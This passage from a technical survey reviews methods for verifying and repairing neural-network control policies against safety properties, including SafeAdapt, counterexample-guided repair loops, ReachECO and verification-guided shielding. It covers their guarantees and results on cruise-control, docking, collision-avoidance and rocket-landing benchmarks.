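*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents training from producing bad candidates, rather than rejecting them afterwards. It starts with a safe policy and a list of the states where some action is unsafe. It then passes intervals through the network, as a verifier does, but for the weights instead of the inputs. This gives a range for each weight, and while all the weights stay within their ranges, the network is certain to choose a safe action in every listed state. During later training, the method moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest end.

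This could prevent interference like the corridor robot's, where an update for property A raised b from 0.3 to 0.8 and broke property B. With w fixed at −1, B holds whenever b is at most 0.6, so this method would stop the update at 0.6, where both properties hold.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds, in which the policy had to learn a new task without becoming unsafe on an old one. The guarantee held for the old task, whereas methods that only discouraged large changes to important weights did not preserve the safety constraints. But the safe ranges don't include every safe policy, so the method can't reach a policy that satisfies both the old and the new requirements if it lies outside them.

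### Loops that may never end

Another approach is to keep every counterexample and require later versions of the network to handle all of them correctly. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when this loop of verification and repair is certain to end. To repair several properties, the loop adds a constraint for each property's counterexamples and verifies the properties separately. It finishes only when all of them hold, so a repair that breaks another listed property can prolong the loop, but the loop can't finish while that property is broken. If the properties are incompatible, the loop can never succeed.

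Even a single property that is easy to satisfy can keep the loop running forever. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a model that computes θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and whose output must never be negative. Any θ of at least 1 works. Each repair chooses the θ closest to zero that fixes all the counterexamples so far. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2.

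A verifier that always returned the worst violation would give x = 1 first, and one repair would be enough. Boetius and colleagues prove that, with such a verifier, the loop ends for linear models and single neurons, given suitable properties. They also show that it can run forever for neural networks if the inputs are unbounded. It is not known whether it always ends for ordinary neural networks with bounded inputs, which is the usual case for a policy. In practice the loops usually end. For the ACAS Xu networks, using the first counterexample found was usually faster overall than searching for the worst one.

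Policies that act over many steps are also harder to repair, because a counterexample may be a starting state from which the policy fails only much later. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes using a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how safe it is to follow the policy from a given state. The method adjusts the policy so that the critic rates the counterexamples as safe. It also adjusts the critic, because a critic that has forgotten an earlier failure may rate it as safe. The repair then has nothing to correct, the verifier finds the same failure again, and the loop can repeat forever. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how well the method works or whether its repairs damage other properties.

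VESPA limits the number of rounds to avoid looping forever, but it may finish without a proof. Some other repair methods are guaranteed to finish. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues prove this in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* for policies made of several decision trees, provided that the number of states is finite, a safe policy exists, and time and memory are unlimited. Their method looks for faults, which are decisions that lead from a state where safety is still possible to one where it can no longer be guaranteed. It then changes the trees' leaf values as little as possible so that the policy takes a different action at every fault found so far.

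The new action may also be a fault, and changing a leaf affects other states that use it, so the loop searches again and adds any new faults to the list. Across 13 planning domains, with very few exceptions, the loop made the policies safer without reducing how often they reached the goal. Each domain has a single failure condition, which can combine several hazards, as CartPole's safe region does.

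## Cruise control: repairing only the states that fail

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) propose ReachECO, which changes the policy's action only in small parts of the state space. They argue that retraining from counterexamples changes the policy everywhere, so it can damage behaviour that was already correct, and that blocking the last action before a violation may come too late. For example, a car approaching an obstacle too fast will hit it however hard it brakes, so the decision that needs changing is several steps earlier.

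ReachECO needs a policy that designers can edit locally. Like Trainify and VESPA, it works on policies that take one fixed action in each of a finite number of boxes, here called cells. Kresse and colleagues use a network that is trained by gradient descent but is equivalent to a digital circuit of small lookup tables. A repair adds a correction to the circuit's output in certain cells and leaves the output in every other cell unchanged.

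### Searching for a safe continuation

The method combines closed-loop verification with a search for better actions:

1. The closed-loop check runs until it reaches a box of states where the policy's action may lead to a violation.
2. ReachECO tries other actions from that box. An action counts as safe only if it avoids a violation from every state in the box.
3. If no action is safe, it goes back one step and looks for two safe actions in a row, then three in a row from the step before that, and so on. Whatever states the first action may lead to, a safe second action must exist for each of them.
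4. Each successful search produces a constraint, which lists the safe continuations it found. A solver then looks for a single policy that meets all the constraints, preferring one close to the original.
5. The verifier resumes from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

ReachECO also records each state where it has shown that no available action can prevent a violation. It then treats these states as unsafe, so it doesn't repeat the same long searches. In a small version of the cruise-control task, this cut the average running time from 163 seconds to 29.

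### When two repairs clash

Each search runs separately, so two constraints may require different actions in the same cell. For example, a hypothetical robot moves forward one row at each step and can also shift one metre left or right. An obstacle in row 3 covers positions 3.5 to 6.5. The policy drives straight ahead from a cell in row 2 that covers positions 4 to 6.

The robot may start in row 1 at position 3.2, where the policy shifts it right, or at 6.8, where the policy shifts it left. It enters the middle cell of row 2 at either 4.2 or 5.8, drives straight and hits the obstacle. To avoid the obstacle, it must shift left from 4.2 but right from 5.8. A policy can assign only one action to the cell, so no policy meets both constraints.

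ReachECO then returns to row 1, where the two starting positions are in different cells. From 3.2, the robot can drive straight twice and pass the obstacle on the left without entering the middle cell. The policy can therefore shift the robot right in the middle cell, as the other starting position requires.

| Start and policy | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left start, original | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.2, collision |
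| Right start, original | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.8, collision |
| Left start, repaired | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Right start, repaired | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

If the constraints still conflict when they all begin at the first step of a run, ReachECO can't go back any further, so it stops and returns "unknown".

### What the method guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about ReachECO:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a repaired policy, no run from the stated starting set reaches an unsafe state within the verified number of steps. If the verifier finds that the set of possible states has stopped growing, the guarantee has no time limit. The proof assumes that the verifier's bounds cover everything the modelled system can do.
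- **Termination.** The method always stops if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. Each round adds a constraint that the current policy breaks, and there are only finitely many policies to rule out. The retraining loops that Boetius and colleagues studied have no such general guarantee.
- **Completeness.** If some policy with the same cells passes the verifier's safety checks, and the search tries every action, ReachECO returns a certified policy. A narrower search has the same guarantee as long as it includes the actions of such a policy.

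An "unknown" result therefore doesn't prove that the task is impossible. The verifier's bounds may be too loose, the cells may be too large, or the search may have left out the needed action.

### Results on cruise control

In the cruise-control task, a car must not hit the car in front, which drives at constant speed. The state consists of the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The reward favours gentle acceleration and braking, with a 2,000-point penalty for a collision. The car can brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so this is a test problem rather than a realistic model of a car.

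At that rate, a car closing at v metres per second needs v²/200 metres to avoid a collision, or 8 metres at 40 metres per second. This formula gives the exact boundary of the safe region, the set of states where braking can still prevent a collision. Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO with and without access to this boundary. The starting states covered about 96% of the safe region for approaching cars within 100 metres.

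ReachECO certified all five policies with no time limit. Before the repair, 12% to 33% of simulated runs ended in a collision, depending on the policy, and afterwards none did. With the boundary supplied, the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

Nearly all of this gain comes from eliminating collisions. The published averages and spreads imply that runs with a collision scored about −2,000 before the repair, while safe runs averaged about 3,870. The repaired policies average 3,861, almost the same as the safe runs before the repair, so the repair seems to have barely reduced performance in ordinary driving.

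The comparison methods started either from the same circuit policies or from ordinary neural networks. The table gives the share of states where the action changed and the average size of the change over all states, on a scale where full braking is 1:

| Method | Type of policy | Boundary supplied | Certified | States changed | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReachECO | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 8.2% | 0.036 |
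| Supervised fine-tuning | Circuit | Yes | Yes | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Neural network | Yes | Yes | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE | Neural network | Yes | Not checked | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | Circuit | No | Yes | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| STLGym | Neural network | No | No | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The comparison on circuit policies is the fairest because both methods repaired the same type of policy. Supervised fine-tuning trained the policy to brake fully in the failing states and keep its old actions in 100,000 safe examples. Its actions still changed almost everywhere, and the average change was nine times as large as with ReachECO. This supports the claim that retraining has widespread effects.

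The neural network results are less one-sided, perhaps partly because the original network was safer than most of the circuit policies. Fine-tuning changed nearly half of the states, but by so little that the average change was the same as ReachECO's. REASSURE, a 2022 method that adds small patch networks around faulty regions, changed even less than ReachECO, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so its safety is unknown.

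STLGym retrains a policy by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the safety requirement. Here the reward was the smallest distance to the other car so far in the run. None of the five training runs produced a policy that avoided every collision in simulation, and in some the original reward fell substantially. This is unsurprising because the new reward gives no credit for gentle driving. The result is evidence against this way of retraining, but a reward that combined both aims might have done better.

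### Docking and a car among obstacles

ReachECO also certified three policies on the spacecraft docking task, for starting positions between 70 and 120 metres from the chief along each axis. Mandal and colleagues' certificates cover starts only up to 11 metres away. One policy needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. None of the three lost any reward.

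In the other task, a car must steer around two obstacles. The original policy had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the result. The simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the changes there may have fixed rare failures or only removed false alarms caused by loose bounds.

### Does a local change protect other properties?

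Repairing only the failing cells largely protects other properties about single decisions. The policy takes the same action outside the repaired cells, so, unlike with retraining, such a property's violation rate can rise by at most the share of its region that those cells cover. If they cover none of it, the rate can't change.

But a repair that changes few cells overall can still change most of the cells where a particular property applies. In cruise control, the changes cluster near the boundary where a collision becomes unavoidable, and a property about driving close to another car would apply to many of the same states. When ReachECO could repair cells only by switching them to full braking, it changed an average of 153 cells. The repaired policy would have violated a limit on hard braking, meant to protect passengers or the car behind, in every one of those cells. When the car starts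 very close to the boundary, only full braking avoids a collision, so no policy could avoid the collision and also obey such a limit.

Properties about whole runs have less protection, because a changed action leads to different states later. Suppose the invented robot must also avoid a wet patch in row 2 between positions 3 and 3.5. The original policy avoids the patch by shifting the robot from 3.2 to 4.2, but the repaired policy sends it straight onto the patch. The repair has broken a property that held before, even though another policy could satisfy both properties. From 3.2, the robot could shift left to 2.2 and then drive straight, avoiding both the patch and the obstacle.

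ReachECO would have found such a route if the designer had included the wet patch among the unsafe states. The proof would then cover all the listed hazards, so a repair couldn't trade one for another, but it could still degrade properties that nobody listed.

The experiments don't test that case. Cruise control has a single safety property, and the car task combines the two obstacles and a limit on the car's heading into one unsafe set. Docking comes closest to checking two properties, because the verifier followed every set of states until it reached the docking area, which establishes arrival as well as the speed limit. But in none of the three tasks did the researchers leave a separate safety property out of the repair and score it before and after.

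### Overriding the policy only where it may fail

A shield, like the one in the Atari study, leaves the policy unedited but needs extra computation at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this computation by using verification to find where the shield can stay off.

A fast sampling method first divides the policy's inputs into regions that are probably safe and regions that contain a failure. Marabou then checks the probably safe regions and moves any that fail into the unsafe group. In a simple navigation task called Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions per policy. Looking up the current input in a list that long would be slow, so the researchers merged the regions into fewer, larger ones. As a result, the shield may turn on in some safe states, but it still turns on in every unsafe one.

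With the shield always on, runs in Particle World took 31 to 40 times as long as without it. Using the shield only in the unsafe regions shortened runs to 13 to 22 times the unshielded time, with the shield active for 29% to 45% of steps. In a second task, mapless navigation, the shield was active for 1% to 62% of steps, depending on the policy. The researchers skipped exact verification in that task to save time, so its unshielded regions are only probably safe.

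Kresse and colleagues describe their repaired policy as closely related to a shield that acts in only a few regions and is built into the policy in advance. Both approaches leave the policy's decisions unchanged where verification finds no problem, and both can send the agent into states it would not otherwise visit. With a shield, these new states don't threaten the listed properties, because the shield can override the policy wherever its decision is unproven. For an unlisted property, though, an override carries the same risk as a repaired cell. A shield can also pick a safe action that is poor for the task.

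### Side effects in collision-avoidance networks

Many researchers have tested repair methods on the ACAS Xu networks, which have ten standard safety properties. These networks would be good for measuring side effects, but most studies repair one property and don't report what happens to the others. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) sets up 36 repair tasks, each with a single violated property. Boetius and colleagues repaired property 2 in 34 networks and compared the repaired networks' outputs with the originals' over a large grid of inputs. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) guarantees property 8 for one network, but only on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space.

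Close agreement with the original network is weak evidence that a repair preserved the other properties, because the regions they cover can be tiny. In a related system called HorizontalCAS, one property covers encounters at 1,500 to 1,800 feet with both aircraft flying fast and almost head-on. This region is about one 80-millionth of the input space by volume. A repair could break the property throughout the region without visibly changing a general accuracy score.

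*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) included one task that required repairing a network for five properties at once. None of the four tools tested could do it. The tools also failed to repair the same network for property 8 alone, which is one of the five, so the difficulty of that property is enough to explain the failure without a conflict between the properties.

The most direct evidence comes from *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021), which studies how repairing one property affects others. The method computes the exact regions where a network breaks a property, adds the corners of those regions to the training data with corrected outputs, and retrains. It checks every property again after each round.

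Yang and colleagues trained 45 HorizontalCAS networks, 11 of which broke at least one of three properties. The method repaired all 11, and no repair caused a violation of another property. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.31 to +2.25 percentage points. They suggest that the properties didn't interfere because their regions are far apart. Another possible reason is that all three properties forbid giving "clear of conflict" the lowest of the five scores. A correction that spread from one property's region into another's would probably push the scores in a direction that helps there too.

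### Repairing a rocket lander

In the second test by Yang and colleagues, a policy has to land a simulated rocket on a moving barge by controlling its main engine and side thrusters. One property applies when the rocket is tilted between 6° and 20° one way and turning further. It forbids a combination of engine angle and side thrust that fails to counter the tilt. The other property is the mirror image. The two regions are only 12° apart but require opposite responses, much like the two walls in the corridor example.

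Three trained policies were unsafe, and the researchers repaired each one five times. They ran new training episodes from the corners of the unsafe regions, penalized unsafe actions, and mixed in experience from the original training. Fixing one property occasionally caused new violations of the other, but all 15 repairs ended with both properties holding, after two to six rounds. The average return rose in 11 repairs and fell in four, by at most 16.5%.

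Every repair ended with a policy that satisfies both properties, so the two are compatible. The temporary losses therefore look like training interference. Exact verification found them, so they weren't sampling errors or false alarms. The paper doesn't report how often they happened. There was also no control group, so some of them could be ordinary drift. The method could correct the losses because it checked both properties after every round.
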